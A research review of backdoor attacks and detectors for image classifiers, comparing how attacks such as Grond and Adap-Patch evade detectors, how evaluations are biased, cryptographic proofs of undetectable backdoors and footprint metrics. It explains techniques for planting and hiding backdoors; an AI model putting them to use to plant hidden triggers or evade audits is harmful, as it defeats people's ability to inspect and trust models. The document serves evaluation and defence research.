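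Neural Cleanse could inspect BadEncoder only through the classifiers built on the encoder, whereas DECREE, a later detector, scans the encoder itself. If DECREE catches BadEncoder, this might only mean that the backdoor is easier to find in the encoder. To establish that BadEncoder is overfitted to Neural Cleanse, a researcher would have to plant a simpler backdoor in an encoder and run both detectors on it. Neural Cleanse would need to catch the simpler backdoor in the classifiers while missing BadEncoder, and DECREE would need to catch both backdoors about equally often.

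### Attacks that passed spectral signatures

SPECTRE and SCAn, both from 2021, analyse the same representations as spectral signatures and activation clustering, but in more sophisticated ways. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) says that the papers on both claim to find nearly all the poison with very few false positives, even when there is little of it.

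Taken at face value, that claim suggests better detectors. As the variance example showed, an attack might pass spectral signatures only because its poisoning rate is low, and a patch backdoor at the same rate might pass too. If SPECTRE caught both, neither attack would have overfitted to spectral signatures.

The researchers who developed SCAn also designed a source-specific attack, which they reported made poisoned and clean representations less separate. Qi and colleagues note that the SCAn researchers' improved analysis could separate the two groups perfectly. With ordinary data augmentation (training on slightly altered copies of the images), Qi and colleagues saw a clear gap even without that analysis. The separation therefore remained, but older methods had more difficulty using it.

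Qi and colleagues then designed two attacks, Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend, to suppress this separation. They found that the attacks could evade detectors that relied on the separation and still succeed often. Neural Cleanse does not rely on it, and in Xu and colleagues' tests it caught 18 of 20 models attacked with one of the two methods.

Confusion training, published in 2023, is another way to detect poisoned samples. The defender trains a model on the suspect data together with batches of clean images that have random labels. The random labels prevent the model from learning the ordinary connection between an image's content and its class, but it can still learn the connection between the trigger and the target class because none of the randomly labelled images contains the trigger. The defender then flags the samples whose labels the model still predicts correctly.

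Xu and Koffas tested this on BadNets, Adap-Patch and their own attack, Grond, at five poisoning rates. Each table cell gives the number of poisoned samples found, then the number of clean samples flagged by mistake. The full training set has 50,000 images.

| Poisoned samples | BadNets | Adap-Patch | Grond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 (5%) | 2,500; 1,568 | 1,808; 116 | 2,499; 671 |
| 1,250 (2.5%) | 1,250; 518 | 1,088; 20 | 115; 7,220 |
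| 500 (1%) | 500; 73 | 494; 570 | 208; 6,690 |
| 250 (0.5%) | 250; 5 | 160; 154 | 90; 6,738 |
| 150 (0.3%) | 150; 222 | 86; 3,825 | 29; 6,349 |

Adap-Patch had passed detectors based on separated representations, but confusion training, which works differently, finds more than half of its poisoned samples at every poisoning rate tested. At a 1% poisoning rate, it finds nearly all of them. At 5%, it finds 72%, with a false-positive rate of only 0.2%.

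Adap-Patch still keeps some of its advantage over BadNets, with leads of 28 points at 5%, 1 point at 1% and 43 points at 0.3%. The 28-point lead may be too large, because confusion training flagged about 13 times as many clean samples in the BadNets test as in the Adap-Patch test. A threshold that allowed as many false positives for Adap-Patch would probably have caught more of its poison. The lead at 0.3% is probably real, because confusion training found fewer of Adap-Patch's poisoned samples despite flagging 17 times as many clean ones as in the BadNets test. The results also vary widely between rates, and with a single result for each, some of that variation may be chance.

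Removing the flagged samples would probably not stop the attack, because 692 of Adap-Patch's poisoned samples remain at 5%, and 150 were enough for a 100% success rate in the bottom row. At 0.3%, the detector is hard to use even as a warning, because only about 2% of the 3,911 flagged samples are poisoned.

### When evasion does carry over

Grond is the best counterexample in this material. Xu and Koffas designed it to leave little trace in the inputs, the representations or the weights. Confusion training catches almost all of its poisoned samples at a 5% poisoning rate but fails badly at lower rates. At 2.5%, it finds 9% of the poisoned samples and flags 15% of the clean ones, which is worse than choosing samples at random. At 1%, it finds 42% of the poisoned samples and flags 14% of the clean ones. This is better than chance, but a defender would have to discard thousands of clean images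 to remove fewer than half of the poisoned ones.

Xu and Koffas attribute this to Grond's trigger resembling the ordinary features of the target class. Confusion training disrupts what the model learns about those features, so it disrupts the backdoor too. This plausibly explains the failures at lower rates, but not the almost perfect result at 5%.

Grond also did well against five model detectors. At a poisoning rate of 5%, Neural Cleanse and Tabor each caught 5 of 20 models, BTI-DBF caught 3, and FeatureRE and Unicorn caught none. That experiment has no simple baseline, but *BAN* provides one for the same dataset and type of network. In that paper, Neural Cleanse caught all 20 BadNets models and FeatureRE caught 14, which would give Grond advantages of 75 and 70 percentage points. Differences in set-up between the two papers may account for part of these gaps, but gaps this large on such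 different detectors are good evidence that Grond is harder to find in general.

The other two detectors provide less evidence. Xu and Koffas appear to have used the original BTI-DBF, which caught only 5 of 20 BadNets models in the earlier tests, so Grond's advantage over BadNets on this detector would be only 10 points. They also say that Unicorn tends to report every class as a target, even in clean models. It is unclear how such a detector could have flagged none of the Grond models, but whatever the reason, that result is poor evidence of stealth.

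The sampling method of He and colleagues gives smaller but broad gains. They applied it to four attacks on CIFAR-10 and tested each against four defences, including spectral signatures, STRIP and Neural Cleanse. Compared with poisoning random samples, it raised the attack success rate after the defence in 15 of the 16 combinations, typically by about 8 percentage points. For BadNets against Neural Cleanse, success rose from 1.1% to 24.6%. These figures combine how well a defence finds the backdoor with how well it removes it, so they are not detection rates. Still, it is hard to explain gains across defences with such different assumptions as overfitting to one of them.

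Sahabandu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Game of Trojans*, found that an attack tuned against one detector could also lower the scores of three others. This evidence for transfer is weaker than it looks, because in this test they also made every class a target, which defeats Neural Cleanse's index without any tuning. Neural Cleanse also had little room to get worse on CIFAR-10, where its AUC for the ordinary attacks was only about 0.6.

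Narcissus, which all three of Abad and colleagues' detectors missed, is another candidate. One of the three, BAN, measures how a model responds to changes in its weights rather than searching for a small patch.

The evidence suggests that an attack that evades one detector usually evades others that rely on the same assumption, but often fails to evade detectors that rely on different ones. Grond and Narcissus are exceptions, so researchers cannot assume that an attack will fail against a held-out detector and have to test it.

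### Who chooses the detectors and the attacks

Researchers who propose an attack choose which detectors to run and which results to publish. Suppose an attack has a 30% chance of evading any given detector, independently of the others. If the researchers try ten detectors, there is a 62% chance that at least three will miss it. A table showing only those three would look like strong evidence of stealth, although detectors usually catch the attack. Readers cannot tell from the table whether other results were left out.

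Even a long list of defences can have an important gap. Xu and Koffas list 17 that they used in their study of Grond and other attacks. The list omits BAN, which some of the same researchers had introduced a year earlier and reported to beat Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and BTI-DBF on average. There may be an ordinary reason for the omission, but BAN did so well in its designers' own evaluation that it would have been one of the more informative tests of an attack meant to resist every defence.

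Researchers who propose detectors have the opposite incentive, because they choose the attacks to test and a detector that catches few of them is hard to publish. Xu and colleagues tested BAN on seven attacks, all of which use false labels. In their main tests it always caught at least 17 of 20 models. Narcissus, the clean-label attack that BAN later missed, was not one of the seven.

A detector's results can also drop when someone else runs it. Wang, Mei and colleagues reported that FeatureRE caught 57 of 60 CIFAR-10 models attacked with BadNets, WaNet or the input-aware method, with one false alarm on 20 clean models. With the same dataset, type of network and attacks, Xu and colleagues reported that it caught 44 of 60, with two false alarms on 20 clean models. Detection of BadNets fell the most, from 20 models to 14. The designers of a method know its settings best, and researchers presenting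 a competing method have little reason to tune it, so the true figure may lie between the two.

Sometimes the same researchers develop both an attack and a detector. One group produced the source-specific attack and SCAn, and several researchers who worked on Adap-Patch later developed confusion training. They understand these attacks unusually well, which helps them build a detector, but they also know which attack it has to catch, so its success against that attack is weaker evidence that it will catch the next one.

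The sequences described here mostly involve famous attacks that later detectors caught, because those are the cases that detector papers report. Attacks that a new detector missed may never appear in its tables, and few people return to test obscure attacks. The published record therefore probably overstates how often later detectors catch earlier attacks, just as attack papers overstate how often detectors miss attacks.

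A detector also stops being held out once attackers design against it. Wang, Mei and colleagues designed an attack against their own detector, FeatureRE, and its accuracy on a mixture of clean and backdoored models fell from 98% to 65%, where guessing would give about 50%. The attack also lowered the backdoored models' accuracy on clean inputs from 94.3% to 87.4%, which a user might notice.

Attack papers already report evading BTI-DBF. *Checkerboard* (2026), which presents a clean-label attack, finds that the images from BTI-DBF's generator are spread almost evenly over the classes, so they do not reveal the target class. The paper's explanation is that BTI-DBF tries to separate the trigger from the image's content, but the attack's trigger overlaps with that content everywhere.

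Blend's trigger covers the whole image too, and the original BTI-DBF detected none of 20 Blend models in Xu and colleagues' tests. *REFINE* (2025) also shows BTI-DBF recovering a trigger very different from the one Blend planted. BTI-DBF's failure to detect Checkerboard may therefore not show that Checkerboard is stealthier than Blend, an attack from 2017. Testing Blend under the same settings would settle whether it does.

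## Defenders who respond, and backdoors no test can find

Attack papers usually test a new attack on existing detectors. The authors can read how each detector works before they choose a trigger, but the people who built the detectors had no chance to study the attack. The fourth premise is that the attack would still go unnoticed by an adaptive defender, who knows how the attack works and chooses or changes the detector in response.

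### Why the order of moves matters

Suppose there are two attacks and two detectors, with these invented detection rates at the same false-positive rate:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack X | 90% | 10% |
| Attack Y | 10% | 90% |

If the defender publicly commits to detector A, the attacker will respond with attack Y, and the defender will catch 10% of the backdoored models. If the attacker commits first, to attack X, the defender will respond with detector A and catch 90%. The available attacks and detectors are the same in both cases, so the results differ only because of who chose second.

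Whoever claims that a defence works or that an attack is stealthy should therefore commit to a method before the other side responds. A defence should be judged by its lowest detection rate against any attack someone might choose after reading about it, and an attack's stealth by the highest detection rate of any detector someone might choose in the same way. A table of misses gives only the highest rate among a few well-known detectors the attacker had already seen, which may be far below the rate of a detector chosen in response.

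Researchers adopted the rule for defences while studying adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that an ordinary model misclassifies them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reported ways around seven of the nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and argued that a defence must also withstand attacks not yet developed. Attacks tailored to the defence under test soon became the standard way to evaluate it. The matching rule for attacks would let defenders tailor their detectors to a backdoor attack before its stealth is judged.

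Sometimes one side has to act first. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, studied two tools that alter people's photographs before they post them, so that facial-recognition models trained on the photographs fail. One of the tools, Fawkes, had more than 500,000 downloads. Users can't change a photograph after someone has collected it, so the alteration has to fool every model later trained on it. A company that knows nothing about the tools can wait for better computer vision, and one that can run them can train a model to resist the alterations.

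Much as with those photographs, an attacker can't revise a poisoned dataset or a downloadable model after release, while defenders can scan it again with each new detector. But a backdoor may do damage before a better detector is available, and an attacker who hosts a model and sells access to it can keep changing it.

### How much the defender may know

The rule from adversarial examples doesn't carry over to backdoors unchanged. An attacker can read a published defence in full, but a defender who has read every published attack may still not know which of them, if any, someone used on the model at hand.

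A reasonable test assumes that the defender knows the attack's method, but not the trigger, the target class or whether the model has a backdoor at all. A defender who also knew the trigger could expose every working backdoor by adding it to a few images and watching the labels change. With no knowledge of the attack, the defender could only run the usual detectors.

Even this test favours the defender, who needs only some detector that catches each attack, whereas a user with an unfamiliar model needs one procedure that catches most attacks. The user could run a separate detector for every known attack, but the false alarms would add up. Twenty detectors that each flag 1% of clean models, with independent errors, would together flag 18% of them. To keep the total at 1%, each detector could flag only about 0.05%, and at that threshold it would miss more backdoors. An adaptive detector that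 works at a 5% false-positive rate can therefore show that an attack leaves a trace, but it may not be much use to someone who has to look for many attacks at once.

### Two responses to Grond

Xu and Koffas tested two ways a defender could respond to Grond, the attack that held up well against several kinds of detector.

For the first, they measured how much each neuron's output changed when they added the true trigger to an image, and removed the neurons that changed most. For each of ten earlier attacks, some setting of this method destroyed the backdoor while keeping the model accurate on clean images. Against Grond, removing these neurons also lowered clean accuracy, which suggests that the backdoor relies on neurons the model also uses to recognize clean images. Xu and Koffas acknowledge that no real defender could use this method, because it needs the trigger. A defender without the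 trigger would have more trouble finding the right neurons, which makes the method's failure against Grond more informative.

The second response was to add noise to the weights and biases of the layers that rescale activations inside the network:

| Noise limit | Clean model: accuracy | Grond model: accuracy | Grond model: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.8% | 94.2% | 98.0% |
| 0.1 | 94.5% | 93.9% | 98.0% |
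| 0.2 | 93.8% | 93.2% | 96.2% |
| 0.3 | 91.2% | 90.1% | 99.1% |
| 0.4 | 85.7% | 88.3% | 99.4% |
| 0.5 | 82.4% | 84.3% | 99.7% |

The strongest noise lowered the Grond model's accuracy by ten points and left the backdoor intact. Both experiments are good evidence that Grond is hard to remove, but neither tests detection.

A defender could turn the noise experiment into a detection test. The attack success rate rises at the higher noise levels, perhaps because a disturbed model drifts towards the target class. If so, a defender without the trigger could disturb the model and check whether it assigns unusually many clean images to one class. BAN, which already works by changing a model's weights, could be adapted for this.

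The choice of pruning also favoured the attack. Xu and Koffas designed Grond to survive defences that look for a few prominent neurons, so it was best prepared for a defender who responded with a better-informed version of such a defence.

Authors who choose the response themselves may unintentionally choose a weak one. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose authors had already tried to evaluate them with adaptive attacks. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and they conclude that the job can't be automated because each defence needs its own careful attack. The result shows that sincere attempts often fall short, but it gives no failure rate for such evaluations, because they don't present the thirteen as a random sample.

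Attack authors face the same incentives, since they would have to work hard to defeat their own result. One successful detector would refute the claim that an attack survives adaptive defenders, but a failed detector is weak evidence for the claim unless someone worked seriously on building it. The best evidence would come from a separate group with time, the attack's code and a reason to find the backdoor.

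### Three claims that sound alike

"Detectors miss this attack" can mean at least three things, which differ in the detectors they cover:

| Claim | Detectors covered | What could support it |
|---|---|---|
| No detector in set S finds it | Those on a fixed list | Running each one with proper controls |
| No detector adapted to it finds it | Any that a defender who knows the method might build | Serious attempts by people who want to succeed |
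| No efficient detector can find it | All that run in a practical amount of time, including those nobody has invented | A mathematical proof |

Even if every detector in S misses an attack, an adapted detector may still catch it. The input-aware attack, for example, got past Neural Cleanse and K-arm, but FeatureRE detected it.

An efficient detector may exist even if every adapted detector that people have tried has failed. The input-aware attack dates from 2020, and FeatureRE, which can catch it efficiently, dates from 2022. In 2021, a defender might truthfully have reported that every attempt to catch the attack had failed, although there was an efficient method that no one had thought of yet.

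Conversely, if no efficient detector can find a backdoor, then no efficient detector in S can, and neither can one that a well-informed defender builds. This holds provided these detectors have no more access to the model than the proof allows.

### Undetectability as a definition

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) gave the claim about all efficient detectors a precise meaning in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. They start from an honest training algorithm. The attacker runs a different algorithm, which returns a model and a secret key for activating the backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for any data distribution, every efficient test *T* satisfies

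|P(T flags an honest model) − P(T flags a backdoored model)| ≤ n^(−ω(1))

"Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, a number that sets the size of the problem. The right-hand side is what cryptographers call negligible: as *n* grows, it eventually falls below 1/*n*, 1/*n*², and 1 over every other fixed power of *n*.

The left-hand side is the gap between the false-positive rate and the detection rate. If a backdoor is undetectable, these rates are nearly equal at every threshold for every efficient detector, so each detector's AUC is close to 0.5. The definition also lets the defender respond after the attacker chooses an algorithm, because "every efficient test" includes tests written by someone who knows the full algorithm but not the secret key.

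Grond falls short of this standard, since Neural Cleanse flagged a quarter of Grond's models at a 5% poisoning rate and none of the clean models in *BAN*. That gap of about 25 percentage points is far from negligible, although no finite experiment can strictly refute a statement about ever larger models.

In the black-box version of the definition, the test can only send inputs to the model and observe the outputs, as STRIP does. In the white-box version, it receives every weight. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that white-box undetectability is strictly stronger because a test with the weights can also run the model, and so can do anything a black-box test can. Neural Cleanse and activation clustering use the model's internals, so a proof of black-box undetectability doesn't cover them.

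### Which models the proofs cover

Under the black-box theorem, every training procedure has a black-box undetectable backdoor if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that someone without the key couldn't find an input on which the backdoored model and the original differ, even by reading the weights. A search for the trigger would therefore fail, although the model's structure might still reveal the backdoor.

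*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes a similar gap in work on language models. In that work, no efficient adversary can activate the backdoor, even with access to the weights. But the method doesn't achieve full white-box undetectability, so a defender who can't activate the backdoor may still be able to detect it.

The white-box theorems are narrower. One covers random Fourier features, a method that trains only the last layer of a network, on top of one layer of random cosine functions. Like encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, it assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. Another covers networks with a single hidden layer of ReLUs, a common type of unit, and assumes that sparse PCA, a statistical problem, is hard to solve.

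In both cases the test may inspect the training data, but the data are clean because the attacker tampers only with the random numbers used in training. The spectral signatures method therefore has no poisoned samples to find. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient method of this kind could distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one without also solving the underlying hard problem.

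In July 2026, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) extended white-box undetectability to deep networks in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. Their theorem requires three things:

- The first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses *n* input values into *m*.
- The remaining layers never stretch or shrink differences between inputs too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, like pixel values.

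Honest and backdoored models then differ by at most about √(m/n) in total variation distance. This distance is the largest gap between detection rate and false-positive rate that any test could achieve, even with unlimited computing power. If the first layer compresses 10,000 values into 100, the bound is about 0.1 before constants and logarithmic factors. The bound covers more tests than the 2022 theorems do, but it allows a gap of several percentage points, which isn't negligible in the cryptographic sense.

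| Theorem | What the test may use | Assumption behind undetectability | Models covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, black-box | Outputs, limited computing | One-way functions exist | Those from any training procedure |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, white-box | Weights and data, limited computing | Lattice problems or sparse PCA are hard | Two types with one hidden layer |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Weights and data, unlimited computing | None | Deep networks that meet the three conditions |

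The backdoor in the 2026 theorem lets the attacker take any input and produce a very different one to which the model gives almost the same output. Unlike the usual kind of backdoor, it has no target class. Honestly trained models of this type also have such pairs of inputs, but under standard cryptographic assumptions nobody can find them efficiently. The main difference is that the backdoored model's maker knows some of these pairs, which helps explain why even unlimited computing power reveals so little.

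Bogdanov and colleagues also ask how much power a backdoor gives its owner. They divide the closest match an outsider can efficiently produce by the match the owner can guarantee, so a ratio above 1 means the owner has an advantage. In their own theorem, the ratio grows exponentially with n/m. The 2022 backdoor in random Fourier features is undetectable, but its ratio is below 1, so outsiders can do better without the key.

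### Backdoors and natural features

Cryptographic proofs concern differences that exist but are very small or too hard to compute. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) raise a more basic problem, arguing that without assumptions about the data, nothing separates a trigger from an ordinary feature.

Researchers pasted hats onto some of the cat images in ImageNet and left the labels correct. The trained model then leaned towards "cat" whenever a hat appeared. The altered images were at least somewhat realistic, and a dataset could easily contain cats in hats by accident. In another case, they changed no training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture makes an ImageNet model inclined to answer "tennis ball", so anyone can use the ball as a trigger. On CIFAR-10, antlers do the same for "deer".

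These examples illustrate the argument but don't prove it, and they are about detection from the data alone. A defender who also had a trusted set of cat pictures might notice that the suspect set had too many hats. But that defender would be relying on an assumption about how common hats should be, and Khaddaj and colleagues say every defence must rely on some form of assumption.

Existing defences can be grouped by the assumption each one makes. Activation clustering assumes that poisoned and clean samples have separable representations, and Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small. Other defences assume that poisoned samples don't improve accuracy on clean inputs, which is false for some clean-label attacks. A fourth group assumes that a model can generalise well from features that appear in more training examples than the attacker could poison. These methods can certify that no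 attack of a given size will succeed, but they can tolerate only a limited number of poisoned examples before accuracy suffers.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose their own assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. A feature's strength is *g(k + 1) − g(k)*, where *g(k)* is the model's average output on examples with the feature after training on *k* other examples that have it. They estimated the strength of a small red square on 1% of CIFAR-10 images by training 100,000 models on random halves of the data. Their detector flags the examples that contain the strongest feature.

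This assumption is appealing because an attacker who violates it plants a trigger that works less well than some natural feature would. However, a clean dataset also has a strongest feature, so the detector will remove harmless examples from clean data unless the defender sets a minimum strength.

### When a defence can exist

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask which kinds of model a defender can protect. Because of the 2022 result, they give the defender one input along with the model, rather than the model alone. The defender must decide whether that input activates a backdoor, which is also STRIP's task.

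They define success by a game:

1. The attacker, who knows the detection method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function *f* from some class.
2. Chance picks a trigger *x\** from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f\** from the same class. It must differ from *f* at *x\** and on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f\** with the trigger, and has to say which.

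Here the attacker responds to the defender, so a method must work against every attacker to win, which is what a user with an unknown model would want.

The trigger has to be chosen at random. If the attacker chose both the original function and the backdoored one after seeing the trigger, either could pass for the original, and the defender could only guess. This is close to the problem of the hats and the antlers. Requiring a random trigger limits how far the results apply in practice, because real attackers usually choose their own triggers.

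With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of winning depends on the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. That chance is about 1 − VC × ε, up to a constant factor, and never below one half, where ε is the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects. If the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in ten million, the defender fails about once in 10,000 games. If it affects one input in a thousand, the defender may do no better than guessing.

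The winning method learns a new function from a small sample of the suspect model's answers, repeats this many times, and takes a majority vote of the learned functions on the input in question. Backdoored inputs are so rare that most samples contain none, which means the vote usually gives the original function's answer. If the model's answer differs from the majority's, the defender rejects the input.

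Defence is harder when the defender has limited computing power. If an algorithm can efficiently learn a class of functions from examples, an efficient defence exists too. But for logical circuits of moderate size, Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence exists, assuming one-way functions and a way to scramble programs so that any two with the same behaviour look alike. For decision trees of moderate size, with uniformly distributed inputs, the defence is faster than any learning algorithm could be. The defender only has to check how deep in the tree the input ends up, because a backdoor that affects very few inputs needs a deep branch, and a random input to the original tree rarely reaches one.

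An undetectable backdoor may therefore be exposed when someone uses it. Goldwasser and colleagues say that anyone who sees a single triggered input for their random-feature backdoor could activate it on other inputs. They also offer a way to weaken backdoors without detecting them, by averaging a model's answers over noisy copies of each input. This works if the attacker's change to the input is small compared with the noise. An attacker who learns the noise level in advance can plan a larger change, so this defence too depends on whether the attacker or the defender acts last.

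### Do the proofs matter for ordinary attacks?

A sceptic could argue that these results have little to do with the attacks in the rest of the literature. The white-box theorems cover networks with one hidden layer or a fixed random first layer, while most image classifiers train every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues call their white-box result a proof of concept and leave open whether the backdoor would survive further training. A 2024 extension to language models needs heavy cryptographic machinery. Its backdoors are undetectable only among models that nobody would ordinarily train, because even the "honest" ones have to contain scrambled circuits, as Bogdanov and colleagues object.

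Most attacks also poison the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues themselves think such attacks can probably be detected, because spectral methods have found the poison.

The sceptic is right that proving some backdoors escape every efficient test is no evidence that a particular attack does. An author can't cite the 2022 theorems to show that a new trigger, planted by poisoning 1% of CIFAR-10, will escape detection.

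The proofs mainly limit what a defender can conclude. Under the black-box theorem, a defender who can only query a model from an untrusted supplier cannot certify it as clean, however many detectors they use. This holds for any architecture, as long as one-way functions exist. For defenders who have the weights, undetectability has been proven only in special cases, but these have broadened from networks with one hidden layer in 2022 to constrained deep networks in 2026. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* aims at ordinary pre-trained image classifiers.

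The definition also sets a standard for calling an attack "undetectable". Goldwasser and colleagues apply it to a 2021 paper on backdoors written directly into a model's weights, which claimed that these backdoors "do not introduce artifacts". They object that the paper bases this claim on beating existing defences, without defining undetectability or proving it from the hardness of a computational problem. They add that some of these backdoors may well be undetectable in the formal sense, but that the 2021 experiments could not show this.

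## Measuring traces directly instead of counting missed detections

Most researchers who propose an attack can neither run every detector nor prove that no detector could find it. In October 2026, Tajalli and colleagues argued that nobody can observe stealth directly, because no finite set of tests covers every way of telling a backdoored model from a clean one. They instead measure footprints, which are differences between clean and backdoored behaviour, in the input images, the representations and the weights. They use detector results only as an outside check.

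Researchers can compare two attacks by the size of the traces they leave, without choosing a detection threshold. They still have to choose a metric, and changing the metric can reverse which attack appears stealthier.

### How to measure a footprint

The simplest input metrics compare an image's pixels with and without the trigger. The ℓ1 norm adds up all the changes, and the ℓ∞ norm takes the largest one. On CIFAR-100, with pixel values between 0 and 1, the BadNets patch has a smaller ℓ1 norm than Bpp (13.3 against 24.3) but an ℓ∞ norm more than 40 times larger (0.839 against 0.0196), because the patch changes a few pixels drastically while Bpp changes many pixels slightly.

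The result also depends on which images the researcher measures. Narcissus uses a weaker trigger in the training data than at test time. On CIFAR-10, the trigger's ℓ2 norm (Euclidean distance) is 3.43 in the training data and 9.98 at test time.

For representations, one of the study's metrics is the silhouette score, which is hard to interpret when poisoned samples form a separate clump for each class they came from, as WaNet's do. Tajalli and colleagues therefore add the class-specific Davies–Bouldin index (CDBI). For each source class, they calculate

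(spread of clean samples + spread of poisoned samples) / distance between the two centres

The clean samples come from the target class. A group's spread is the average distance of its samples from its centre. With spreads of 2 and 1, the result is 0.5 when the centres are 6 apart and 2 when they are 1.5 apart. The CDBI is the average over source classes, and a higher value means more overlap and so a smaller footprint.

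The study calculates the CDBI from a two-dimensional t-SNE plot, which does not preserve distances. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the resulting ranking of attacks correlates only moderately (0.52 and 0.53) with the ranking from the full representations. The researchers acknowledge that the index can compare attacks only within one stated plot.

The best-known metric for the inside of a model is trigger-activated change (TAC), which Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*. It applies to a channel, one of the feature maps that a layer of a convolutional network computes:

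TAC = average over clean images *x* of ‖F(x) − F(x with trigger)‖

Here F is the channel's output. If a channel outputs (1, 2) for a clean image and (4, 6) for the same image with the trigger, its TAC is 5. In a BadNets model, Zheng and colleagues found a few channels with extremely high TAC, which suggests that the backdoor depends heavily on them.

A defender can't calculate TAC without the trigger, so Zheng and colleagues looked for a substitute. They found that channels with high TAC usually also had a high UCLC, an upper bound on how much a channel's output can change per unit of change in the input. The bound depends only on the weights. Their removal method, CLP, deletes channels whose bound is far above the average for their layer. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, it reduced the average attack success rate from 98.7% to 2.8%.

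Neither figure is enough alone, since a channel may respond to the trigger without affecting the output, or be highly sensitive to things other than the trigger. Tajalli and colleagues combine them into the TAC–UCLC product (TUP):

TUP = (TAC in the backdoored model / TAC in a clean model) × UCLC

They average this over the channels of the last convolutional layer, which can hide a backdoor that uses very few channels. DFBA, an attack that changes a finished model's weights directly, uses one channel per layer. On CIFAR-10, the study reports the TAC of the highest channel, which is 413 for DFBA and no more than 15 for any other attack. Yet DFBA's TUP is 10.2, lower than the 16.2 and 23.1 of the two BadNets models.

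### Ten attacks in three spaces

The main experiment used ResNet18, a common image classifier, and four datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and Imagenette, a set of ten easily recognised ImageNet classes. Nine attacks at two poisoning rates on four datasets make 72 configurations. A tenth attack, DFBA, poisons no data, so it adds only one configuration per dataset, for a total of 76.

The table shows each attack's average footprint as a percentile among the configurations on the same dataset, where 0 is the smallest.

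| Attack | Trigger | Inputs | Representations | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | patch | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Blend | faint picture | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| WaNet | warping | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Bpp | coarser colours | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Adap-Patch | several patches | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Adap-Blend | faint picture | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Narcissus | optimised pattern | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
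| Grond | optimised pattern | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| DFST | style filter | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| DFBA | patch | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

Bpp leaves the smallest traces in the inputs, Adap-Patch in the representations and Grond in the weights. A general claim that an attack is stealthy can therefore be misleading. Bpp's trigger, for example, is the hardest to see by these metrics, but its traces inside the model are among the larger ones.

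The input column may be a poor measure of how visible a trigger is to people. BadNets, whose patch is plainly visible, gets a lower figure than Grond, whose trigger Xu, Koffas and two co-authors designed to be imperceptible. A patch does well on the average of the ten metrics because it leaves most of the image unchanged.

Tajalli and colleagues then asked whether the metrics are interchangeable. For every pair of metrics, they calculated the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if both metrics rank the configurations identically, 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. They did this within each dataset and for all 76 configurations pooled. The table shows the correlations averaged over pairs of metrics.

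| Metrics compared | Within datasets | Pooled | 95% interval, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input with input | +0.69 | +0.66 | 0.43 to 0.80 |
| Representation with representation | +0.61 | +0.57 | 0.42 to 0.65 |
| Weight with weight | +0.50 | +0.27 | −0.04 to 0.52 |
| Input with representation | −0.09 | −0.11 | −0.41 to 0.24 |
| Input with weight | −0.28 | −0.24 | −0.41 to 0.07 |
| Representation with weight | +0.42 | +0.35 | 0.20 to 0.49 |

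The researchers resampled whole attacks because configurations of one attack share a trigger and code. There are only ten attacks, so the intervals are wide.

The results strongly support the claim that a metric from one space cannot replace a metric from another. Metrics agree more within a space than across spaces, by an average of 0.50 (interval 0.28 to 0.62). Some of the agreement within spaces comes from near-duplicates such as TUP, which contains two other metrics. With three derived metrics removed, the gap is still 0.35 and the interval still excludes zero.

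The evidence is weaker for a trade-off in which attacks that leave smaller traces in the inputs leave larger ones in the weights, because that interval includes zero. One pair, the ℓ1 norm and TUP, has a clearly negative correlation, but part of it may come from TUP's formula, which divides by the change the trigger causes in a clean model. A larger trigger usually changes the clean model more, which lowers TUP unless the change in the backdoored model grows just as fast.

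The weight metrics UCLC and TAC also barely correlate (pooled correlation 0.05), so calling an attack "quiet in the weights" means little unless the author names the metric.

### Failed backdoors look quiet

A backdoor that never formed leaves almost no trace. Tajalli and colleagues trained Bpp and WaNet on Imagenette at poisoning rates of 5% and 0.3%. DSWD, the representation metric in this table, measures how far the trigger shifts the distribution of representations.

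| Attack and poisoning rate | Attack success rate | DSWD | TAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bpp, 5% | 73.6% | 1.34 | 59.2 |
| Bpp, 0.3% | 1.0% | 0.040 | 0.394 |
| WaNet, 5% | 97.2% | 1.73 | 64.0 |
| WaNet, 0.3% | 61.0% | 0.474 | 2.55 |
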